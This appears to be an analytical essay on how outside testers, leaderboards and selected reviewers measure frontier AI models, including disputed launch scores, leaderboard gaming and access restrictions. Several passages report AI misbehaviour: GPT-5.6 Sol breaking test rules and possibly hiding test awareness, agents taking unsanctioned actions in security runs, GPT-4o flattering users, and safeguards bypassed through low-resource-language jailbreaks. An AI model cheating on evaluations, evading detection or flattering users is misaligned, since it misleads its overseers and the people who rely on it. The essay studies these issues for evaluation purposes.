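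On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reported 59.3% for Astra. *Knowledge Work*, a leaderboard from the data company Snorkel AI, gives Astra a pass rate of 42.6% on version 1.1 of the same benchmark. The two figures are probably not on the same scale, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated. OpenAI's table also gives the rival Fable 5 a score of 48.7%, more than twice the 22.0% that the benchmark's evaluators found in June. Snorkel AI also lists a separate "score" of 73.1% for Astra, alongside its pass rate. Without the exact version, set of tasks and scoring rule, an outsider cannot tell how much of the 17-point difference is due to Astra itself.

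OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that kept the launched version from writing such attacks. The score therefore has little bearing on what a subscriber could do with Astra in September, though it is useful to people who worry that someone will steal the model or get around its safeguards.

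Some of the launch figures also changed after publication. *Fortune* compared saved copies of the announcement and found five altered results, according to The Next Web. Astra's rate of made-up statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluation results vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. That is believable, and it is a good reason not to make much of a two-point lead in a company's launch table.

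OpenAI had a similar episode with o3, an earlier reasoning model. In December 2024, it let ARC Prize test a preview on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The preview scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize then tested the version released in April 2025, which scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, too many attempts failed to finish for a fair score. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and that every version on sale used less computing than the preview. The preview had also been trained on most of the benchmark's public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed.

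The released o3 also scored lower than the preview on FrontierMath. OpenAI had announced a score of just over 25% in December, but Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower figure, close to Epoch AI's, but the higher one got the attention. A forecaster who expected the released model to match the preview would have been more than 30 points too high on the puzzles and about 15 too high on the mathematics. The December scores were much better evidence of what OpenAI could do at great expense.

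### Models without names

Testers who look carefully can usually find out about a harness or a fallback, but for the first two days after Fable 5's launch, one of its safeguards gave no visible sign. To stop people from using Fable 5 to build competing AI models, Anthropic made it perform worse on such work and did not tell users when this was happening. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on the engineering of large AI systems during those days could have recorded weak results and blamed the model.

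Anthropic replaced this invisible safeguard with an ordinary fallback by 11 June and apologised. The apology, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explained that the company could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false alarms. A visible one is easier to work around, so Anthropic expected to block more innocent requests until its classifiers improved. The change was still worthwhile for outside measurement, because testers can count and report refusals but cannot correct for an impairment they cannot detect.

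On LMArena, a public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, which stops people from favouring a brand. It turns millions of these votes into a rating for each model. Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names, and the models' real identities can stay secret for weeks.

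Models entered secretly on public comparison sites sometimes give outsiders early warning of a release. In spring 2024, visitors to one site noticed an unusually good model named "gpt2-chatbot" and guessed that it came from OpenAI. Company staff later confirmed that one of the secret entries was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched that May. But visitors can't choose when they get a secret model, can't run a fixed set of questions on it and don't know whether its developer will ever release it.

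*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the arrangement let developers enter several private variants and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

The difference between identical copies matters because the highest of many noisy ratings is probably partly luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 points, the top-rated variant will score about 20 points above its true level on average. In practice the variants differ in quality, so some of the top variant's lead will be real. LMArena's operators disputed the paper's conclusions, saying that any developer could test privately and that new votes after a release correct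 a lucky start. New votes do correct it eventually, but only if the developer releases the same variant that earned the rating.

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, but the weights it published were for a different version. When LMArena added the published version a few days later, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the original entry was a customised model, and LMArena changed its rules. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results, according to The Next Web.

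### When early results are too low, and when they are too high

Early tests can underestimate or overestimate the model that is eventually released. Anthropic kept training Mythos Preview after giving AISI a checkpoint, so the early result was too low. OpenAI showed o3 at its most expensive and then sold a version that was cheaper to run, so the early result was too high. The date of a test is therefore a poor guide unless one also knows whether the developer was still improving the model or already cutting its cost.

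Outsiders' tests tend to understate a model's ability when they are restrictive. When AISI estimates the length of security task a model can complete, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. It says this limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate an estimate. Tests also tend to understate ability when they use a standard harness for a model trained to work with a different one, or when they count refusals as failures.

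Test results tend to overstate how well the eventual product will perform when the developer chose the test conditions, especially if it could try several and report the best result. In its notes to the Astra results, OpenAI says that each score is the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort. Customers who pay by the token will often choose a lower level. OpenAI adds that some of the tests ran in its research environment, which may give slightly different answers from ChatGPT. An independent test can also overstate a product's performance, as Mercor's June test of Fable 5 did because Anthropic tightened the model's safeguards afterwards.

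Whether a score is too high or too low also depends on what the reader wants to know. Fable 5's score of 55.56% on science questions is far too low as a measure of the model's knowledge, but about right as a measure of what a developer would get without turning fallback on. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench may be exactly right about the model's ability and far too high for what an ordinary subscriber would get. Publishing two scores, as Vals AI does, is so useful because a hospital choosing a research assistant and an official worried about stolen weights can each use the one that fits, although a test of Mythos 5 would be better still for the official.

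## What do price tiers, usage caps and regional limits hide?

Price tiers and usage caps limit how many attempts people can make and how much computing the model uses on each one, so even a tester with the right version may not be able to run it often enough to learn much. Regional limits exclude whole groups of observers, along with the languages and jobs they would have tested the model on.

### Expensive plans and high effort

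Reasoning models generally do better when they use more computing on a question, and companies tend to charge for it. In August 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of thought in parallel, to subscribers of its Ultra plan at about $250 a month. Even subscribers were limited to a fixed number of prompts a day, which was ten according to Google's help pages that September. At that rate, a subscriber would have needed 20 days to run the 198 questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark once.

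The "max" and "ultra" modes of GPT-5.6 posed a similar problem in 2026, because they use more tokens per answer. Yet testing only at low effort can be very misleading, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Leaderboards often report scores from expensive settings. When Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by about 13 points on the hardest FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI had run every model at maximum reasoning effort, according to The Decoder. Someone using the default setting might not notice much improvement.

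The cost of a full outside evaluation depends mostly on how long the tasks are. In spring 2025 Artificial Analysis put the cost of running seven benchmarks at about $2,770 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and about $110 for GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning. A university group could pay that, though perhaps not for every new model. Long security tasks may be harder to afford. At GPT-5.6 Sol's output price, one of AISI's 100-million-token attempts at its simulated company network would cost at most $3,000, or $30,000 for ten. The actual cost would be considerably lower, because most of the tokens in such a run are text the model rereads, and developers charge less for those.

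Invited testers rarely had to worry about usage limits. The first participants in Project Glasswing shared $100 million in usage credits, an average of about $2 million each, according to CPO Magazine. Subscribers had much tighter limits. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, people on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). AInauten's *AI Model Release Tracker* noted that the company later moved the date to 12 July but kept the cap.

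Some abilities only show up in heavy use. The payments company Stripe, an early tester, reported that Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic included this in its launch announcement, so it is presumably among the company's best results. Ordinary subscribers couldn't check how typical it was, because they had neither a codebase that large nor a high enough usage allowance.

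### What ten attempts can miss

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.98, so the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.98ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, if the true rate is 2% | Highest success rate that is still plausible if every attempt fails |
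|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 6% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |
| 149 | 95% | 2% |

The last column gives the success rate at which a tester would still see only failures one time in twenty. A model that fails ten times in a row might still succeed at the task a quarter of the time, so ten failures don't show that it can't do the task.

Most casual users try something only once or twice, so they will usually miss an ability this rare. Together they may make many attempts, but nobody adds up the results. If 10,000 people each try the task once, about 200 will succeed and 9,800 can truthfully say that it didn't work. Some of the 200 won't realize they succeeded, because a correct proof looks much like a wrong one to someone who can't check it.

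Rare successes matter most when attempts are easy to check. An attacker can have a program test each piece of code the model writes and keep whatever works. At a 2% success rate, the attacker needs 50 attempts per success on average, which adds expense but isn't much of an obstacle.

The same arithmetic applies to failures. After a security incident, AISI reviewed 122 test runs, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8%. If every run had carried the same risk, a tester limited to ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. The runs used different models, so the true risk surely varied, but a small evaluation could easily have missed the problem.

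More attempts help less when they are all alike. A badly worded prompt may fail a hundred times for the same reason, and a tester who relied on the formula would then be far too confident. Different people word prompts differently, which is one advantage a large public has over a single laboratory with a large budget.

### Late in Europe, or closed to some owners

Europeans have often had to wait for new AI products. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora on 9 December 2024 and brought it to the European Union and the United Kingdom on 28 February 2025, 81 days later. It opened Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to American subscribers on its $200 plan in January 2025 and to most of its other markets in February, but the EU got it later. For the first weeks, anyone who wanted to study Operator had to be in the United States and subscribe to the $200 plan.

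Meta's April 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models gave no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, except as users of products that others had built. An independent researcher in Paris could read about the models but had no licence to test them. That September, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it doesn't support, such as China. The rule applies wherever the company operates.

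The best-documented European delay of 2026 affected a public authority, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. Anthropic offered ENISA its Mythos model after a meeting with the European Commission on 29 May, but the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA got Mythos 5 on 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It did not get Mythos 5.1, a newer version that existed by then, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported.

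OpenAI gave ENISA access much sooner. The agency already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, and it had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. So the agency's location can't by itself explain the wait for Mythos. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* adds that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing, which will make the agency's findings harder to compare with anyone else's.

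### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied, but argued that the finding was narrow and that other available models could do the same things.

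The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026) had a script sending a one-word greeting to Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got its last reply at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time on Friday, and the next attempt failed, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

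The British government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, and export specialists doubted that the law covered models that people use remotely without receiving them. On 23 June the legal start-up Legion went to court because its developers in Canada had lost access, SC Magazine UK reported.

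On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign partners in Project Glasswing still had to wait. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier and agreed to look for security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. The public had been able to use it for three days before losing access for almost three weeks.

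### What happened to the testing

Most quick, automated evaluations got done despite the halt. Artificial Analysis had tested Fable 5 before its launch, and Vals AI had scores too. On the day of the order, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) listed Fable 5 at the top of its new version of FrontierMath. Slower research was harder to complete. A month-long study of how programmers' work changes, for example, could hardly have started. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, expected the halt to cut short an early period of security experimentation.

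Testers couldn't simply resume in July either, because the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. A study that combined June and July results would have mixed two different products. Mercor's ten-point drop in software engineering suggests how large the difference could be.

While the public had no access to the model, researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reported that the researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". That may be right, but outside testers could not check it until the model was available again, and by then the old safeguards were no longer in place.

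Authorities abroad had different levels of access. The UK's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and was running Mythos 5 in July. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have access, although Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing access because of the order. The order interrupted ENISA's negotiations, but it can't account for the whole delay, since the talks went on for another ten weeks after the controls ended.

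Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September, although comparable American organisations got it, according to a *Financial Times* report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The British government pointed out that AISI had run pre-release tests on GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

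According to reports on 25 September, AISI would not get new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), so the withholding apparently went beyond one model. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a report in *The Telegraph* that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If that is accurate, the US government was behind at least part of the September restrictions, and an outsider who blamed the companies would have been wrong.

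### Could a few evaluators stand in for the public?

For rare abilities that somebody can define in advance, price tiers, usage caps and regional limits generally matter little as long as a few well-funded evaluators have access. A million subscribers typing into a chat window would never have measured what AISI did on its simulated networks. A larger budget for AISI would help measure such abilities.

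The reply holds only if the evaluators keep their access, and in September the UK's AISI did not. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, so the restriction may have excluded the stronger of the two. Testing later is a poor replacement. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI then misses the period when the developer can still change the safeguards before launch. A written commitment to give access may not be enough either. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence institute, says that the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it.

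Evaluators also tend to find what they are looking for. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. They found no universal way round them, but Anthropic warned that narrower ones probably existed. Amazon's researchers then found a narrower one. This is a fairly good argument for having more independent teams test a model, but it doesn't show that the general public is needed, because Amazon's researchers are not casual users.

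An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a better example of what the public can catch. It made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. OpenAI's own evaluations didn't include a test for flattery, and their results looked fine. So did those of a small trial with users, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Once everyone had the update, many people noticed the flattery, and complaints spread so quickly that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

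A few researchers can find some of a model's weaknesses in other languages, but not all of them. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, against less than 1% in English. The three researchers could discover this with translation software, but they could not have judged whether the model's medical advice in Zulu was clear and tactful, or whether a nurse in Durban would find it useful. That requires Zulu speakers and nurses, and evaluating the model on tax law in Portugal or school essays in Korea likewise requires people who know the language and the subject.

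How often safeguards block harmless work also depends on what people ask. Anthropic can estimate this from its traffic, but outsiders have only their own requests and other people's complaints. Small tests also tend to miss very rare failures. If a serious failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, an evaluator who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while 100 million public conversations would contain about a thousand cases. Outsiders can't calculate the rate from users' reports, because they don't know how many conversations went well. But an evaluator who learns of the failure from those reports can recreate the situation and run it enough times to measure how often the failure occurs there.

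## How far can the reports of chosen testers be trusted?

While a model is in limited preview, most independent news of it comes from testers whom the developer or a government has approved. Their reports can mislead even when every tester is skilled and honest. The developer may have picked people likely to be pleased. Testers may soften their criticism because they want early access to the next model. A confidentiality agreement may stop them from publishing their least welcome findings. Each of these problems needs its own remedy. A right to publish, for example, would address the confidentiality problem, but making an unusual group of testers more typical would still require inviting a wider range of people.

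### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the day the restricted preview began. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint of the model, through the API
- a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards
- the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers
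- a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness
- updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot report on the risks of advanced models

METR therefore knew which version it was testing, which some of Fable 5's testers could find out only by searching their logs.

In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. The two organisations informally understood that these staff would check for confidential information and not interfere with the conclusions about risk. METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone after the review, and that it may freely publish any part that relied only on information now public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to interpret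 the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", although it considered the arrangement an excellent step towards working out how to run outside evaluations.

METR tried to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model should complete about half the time. Sol broke the rules of the test more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness, so the estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which Sol broke them.

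| Scoring of rule-breaking runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so different scores on a few runs can change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the rule-breaking runs, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

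Even the ranking of the leading models depended on the scoring. METR had earlier given Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol's lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, would put it behind that model and roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The two higher estimates could put it well ahead. Somebody who saw only one of the three could have been misled about which company was ahead. METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

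Deep access did not by itself give METR a firm number, and more of the same access probably would not have helped, because METR lacked long tasks and Sol kept breaking the rules. Access may even have made the result less certain, but usefully so. A tester who could not read the model's reasoning might have missed some of the rule-breaking, counted those runs as successes and confidently published a much higher number.

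METR did reach a conclusion about risk, judging that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement seems reasonable, but it was less independent than METR's own measurements. OpenAI could also have blocked such a conclusion if the scores were not yet public.

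Apollo Research, another AI safety group with early access, found that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, but wrote that a future model with a much cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, testers cannot rule that out before a release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

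### The people a company invites

A couple of weeks before launching GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, OpenAI invited five software developers, including Simon Willison, to its headquarters. Willison (2025) writes that he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release waiver. The five were then paid to spend a couple of hours experimenting with the new models while a professional crew filmed them.

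The handful of reviewers with early access all said they were pleased, according to Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*. They also had criticisms. Willison called GPT-5 his new favourite model but said it was not a dramatic departure from earlier ones. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, wrote that it often made things up when it answered without extended reasoning.

The public was much less pleased. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that users posted examples of simple mistakes in mathematics and geography, and complained that they could no longer choose older models. OpenAI soon brought those models back.

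There is a little evidence that OpenAI picked testers who already liked its models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* notes that the economist Tyler Cowen, who had early access and wrote an enthusiastic review, had also been a big booster of OpenAI's o1 and o3, though those models may have deserved the praise. The testers' profession probably mattered more. GPT-5 seemed to be at its best in programming, and the five people at the filmed event were developers. Their delight could be sincere and still be a poor guide to what a schoolteacher would think.

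The public may also have judged a worse product. GPT-5 used software to send each question either to a fast model or to one that reasoned for longer. That software broke for part of a day during the launch, and Sam Altman said GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Theo Browne, one of the five developers, loved the model he tried in advance. He later said the released GPT-5 was not the same, according to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*. So the gap between the reviewers' opinions and the public's does not measure selection bias alone, and nobody has separated the causes.

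Some simple arithmetic shows how large the error from selection could be. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 100 organisations could make serious use of a new model. The developer gives 20 of them access, and 16 of the 20 report a major advance. It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all 100 would agree, but nobody has asked the other 80. Let *q* be the share of those 80 who would also report a major advance if they had the model. Then

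true share = (0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × *q*) = 0.16 + 0.80*q*

If none of the excluded organisations would agree, *q* is 0 and the true share is 16%. If all of them would, *q* is 1 and the true share is 96%. Economists call these limits Manski's bounds, after Charles Manski, who developed the approach around 1990. The gap between them is 80 percentage points, the same as the share of organisations without access. Even if the 20 testers did more work and reported with perfect accuracy, the gap would not narrow, because the missing information is about the organisations without access.

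If we assume the testers are at least as favourable as the rest, *q* is at most 0.8, so the true share is at most 0.16 + 0.64, or 80%, and the range narrows to between 16% and 80%. This assumption is plausible when a developer invites its keenest customers. It is less plausible when the first users are large companies with expert staff and good tools, who may be harder to impress than a small firm with neither. If the testers are no more favourable than the rest, *q* is at least 0.8 and the true share lies between 80% and 96%. An outsider who does not know how the developer chose the testers cannot tell whether 80% is too high or too low.

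The way the testers were chosen is a bigger problem than their number. If the developer had picked the same 20 organisations at random, the usual calculation would put the share of all organisations that would see a major advance at roughly 60% to 95%. That range is wide, but it rules out the possibility that most would see no major advance.

### What testers could lose

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It is funded by donations, which it cannot take from employees of the leading AI companies. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens.

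Access may matter more to an evaluator than money. METR lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models from March 2023 to September 2026, and it worked with a developer on 12 of them. The other three were about models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights that anyone can download. METR sometimes tests other companies' models without the companies' help, but only after release. To examine an unreleased model on a company's servers, it needs that company's consent.

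An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still criticise the company. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. It then gave METR non-public material to review the argument. METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The two still worked together afterwards on an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which METR published on 22 September.

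This is good evidence that a chosen tester can criticise a company and keep its access. But METR is well known, and people would notice if Anthropic dropped it. A freelance reviewer is in a weaker position. If the reviewer isn't invited next time, neither the reviewer nor the readers will know whether a critical article was the reason.

Testers can also damage their reputations by being too generous. When the public turned against GPT-5, people called Browne a shill for having praised it, according to Birchtree. Reviewers who make a living from their audience's trust therefore have a reason to be careful with praise, although the reason is weaker if most readers forget the review by the next launch. Disclosure also helps readers judge a review. Willison, for example, told his readers that OpenAI had paid for his time.

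The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, accepts donations and free computing from AI companies. It tries to limit their influence with published rules. It names all its donors, and board members or staff with a personal interest in a company must withdraw from decisions about it. Sponsors get no access to the private questions and no say in when results appear. These rules cannot remove every motive to please a donor, but they make it easier for outsiders to notice problems.

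### What testers may publish

In November 2024, about 300 artists had early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator. On 26 November, some of them posted a working link to it in protest on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could use it. OpenAI closed access for all the artists after three hours. About 20 testers, or about 7% of the group, took part, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*.

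In the open letter *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues objected that hundreds of artists were testing Sora without pay. They also wrote that OpenAI had to approve every output before an artist could share it, and that the programme was therefore more about publicity than about creative expression and critique. According to Goldman's *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (2024), OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that artists did not have to give feedback or even use the tool. The company also said that it required artists only to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024).

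The protesters complained about pay, control and the direction of the product. They did not say that Sora worked badly or that OpenAI had suppressed a bad review. Still, if OpenAI approved every clip, outsiders could learn very little from the clips about Sora's typical quality. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had found the same problem with GPT-2 in 2019, when picking the best stories hid the differences among ordinary ones. Until the leak, the public had seen several videos that OpenAI released in February 2024 and occasional demonstrations after that. The leak let people type in their own prompts for three hours and see the failures too.

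OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports on its models began as an exception and became the usual arrangement between them. METR's report on GPT-5, in August 2025, needed OpenAI's approval, and METR noted then that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. METR disclosed the same terms for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and they applied again to the Sol report in June 2026.

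According to a list from Lucas Sato, who works at METR, the organization removed three things from the GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with the company. He said none of this affected the conclusions. Readers have to take his word for that, but they know what kind of evidence is missing. A list like this reveals almost none of a company's confidential information, and every tester whose reports a company has the right to review could publish one.

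METR has six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, the timetable for testing it or the company that made it, and they refer to the model by a code name. These precautions make leaks less likely, and companies might not share unreleased models without them. But they also mean that if a company blocked an entire report, few people even inside METR would know.

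Missing reports can greatly distort the public picture even if nobody says anything false. Suppose again that there are 20 testers, and that ten think the model is a major advance and ten do not. Eight of the satisfied testers publish, but only two of the unimpressed ones do, because the others fear losing access, fail to get approval or see no point in writing about a disappointment. Eight of the ten published reports are favourable, so most testers seem to have been impressed when only half were.

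If half the testers are satisfied and half are unimpressed, and a share *a* of the satisfied testers and a share *b* of the unimpressed ones publish, the favourable share of published reports is *a* / (*a* + *b*). This share depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*.

| Satisfied testers who publish | Unimpressed testers who publish | Favourable share of published reports |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
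| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 5% | 94% |

A reader who knows that there were 20 testers can allow for the ones who said nothing. If eight of the ten who reported are satisfied, then between 8 and 18 of the 20 are, or 40% to 90%. Without that total, a reader cannot calculate the range and may not suspect that any reports are missing. OpenAI did not say how many Daybreak organisations got GPT-6 Astra first, and Google did not say how many Fairwind partners got Gemini 4 Argon first. Publishing the number of testers would reveal no trade secrets and would make the silence of some of them much easier to interpret.

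### Private questions and data retention

A tester may also be unwilling to share its test questions with the company. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Fable 5 because of Anthropic's 30-day data-retention rule, but offered to post results if it could run the tests without handing over its questions.

The ARC-AGI puzzles are useful only if they are new to the model. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to those servers. If the puzzles later ended up in training data, even by accident, a future model could score well by remembering them. ARC Prize therefore asks every company whose models it tests to sign a zero-retention agreement, which means keeping none of the data. It calls these puzzles "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak anyway. It also replaces the benchmark roughly once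 a year and checks whether models are starting to do suspiciously well on the semi-private puzzles compared with the public ones.

Anthropic also had a serious reason for its retention rule, since it wanted to be able to look back through the data for misuse. But such a rule discourages the most careful testers most. Testers who have spent a year writing secret questions, so that no model could have trained on them, may lose the value of all that work by sending them to Anthropic, while testers whose questions are already on the internet lose nothing. The remaining tests will then include too many that a model could have seen in training, which are the most likely to give scores that are too high.

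This obstacle did not persist for every Fable model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3, dated 9 November 2026. It is unclear whether Anthropic made an exception to its rule or the foundation accepted a compromise. Either way, the trouble over Fable 5 came in its first days, when people were most eager to know how good it was.

### When chosen testers do better than a crowd

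In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader argues that testing before a release rarely captures everything about a model's performance, and that it takes millions of real users to find its limits. He is right about unexpected failures, as GPT-4o's flattery of its users showed. His argument is much weaker for judging how good a model is on average, or how much better it is than the last one.

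The crowd that judged GPT-5 in its first days was a biased sample too. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and only a tiny, self-selected fraction posted complaints on social media. With a sample like that, Manski's bounds on the share of all users who were dissatisfied would run from almost 0% to almost 100%. Many of those who complained had also used the product while its question-sorting software was broken, and could not have known it. Platformer's columnist thought the day of release was the worst day to review a model. He had needed months of use to decide that o3 was the best model for most of his purposes.

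Fixed sets of tests can avoid much of this. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, used problems it could also give to GPT-5.5. It found Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger at offensive security, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, whereas OpenAI had described Sol as "a step function better". On 11 long scenarios, Sol succeeded 28% of the time on average, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Both models solved all 22 problems in an easier set at least once. On a very difficult set, Sol solved 19 of 197.

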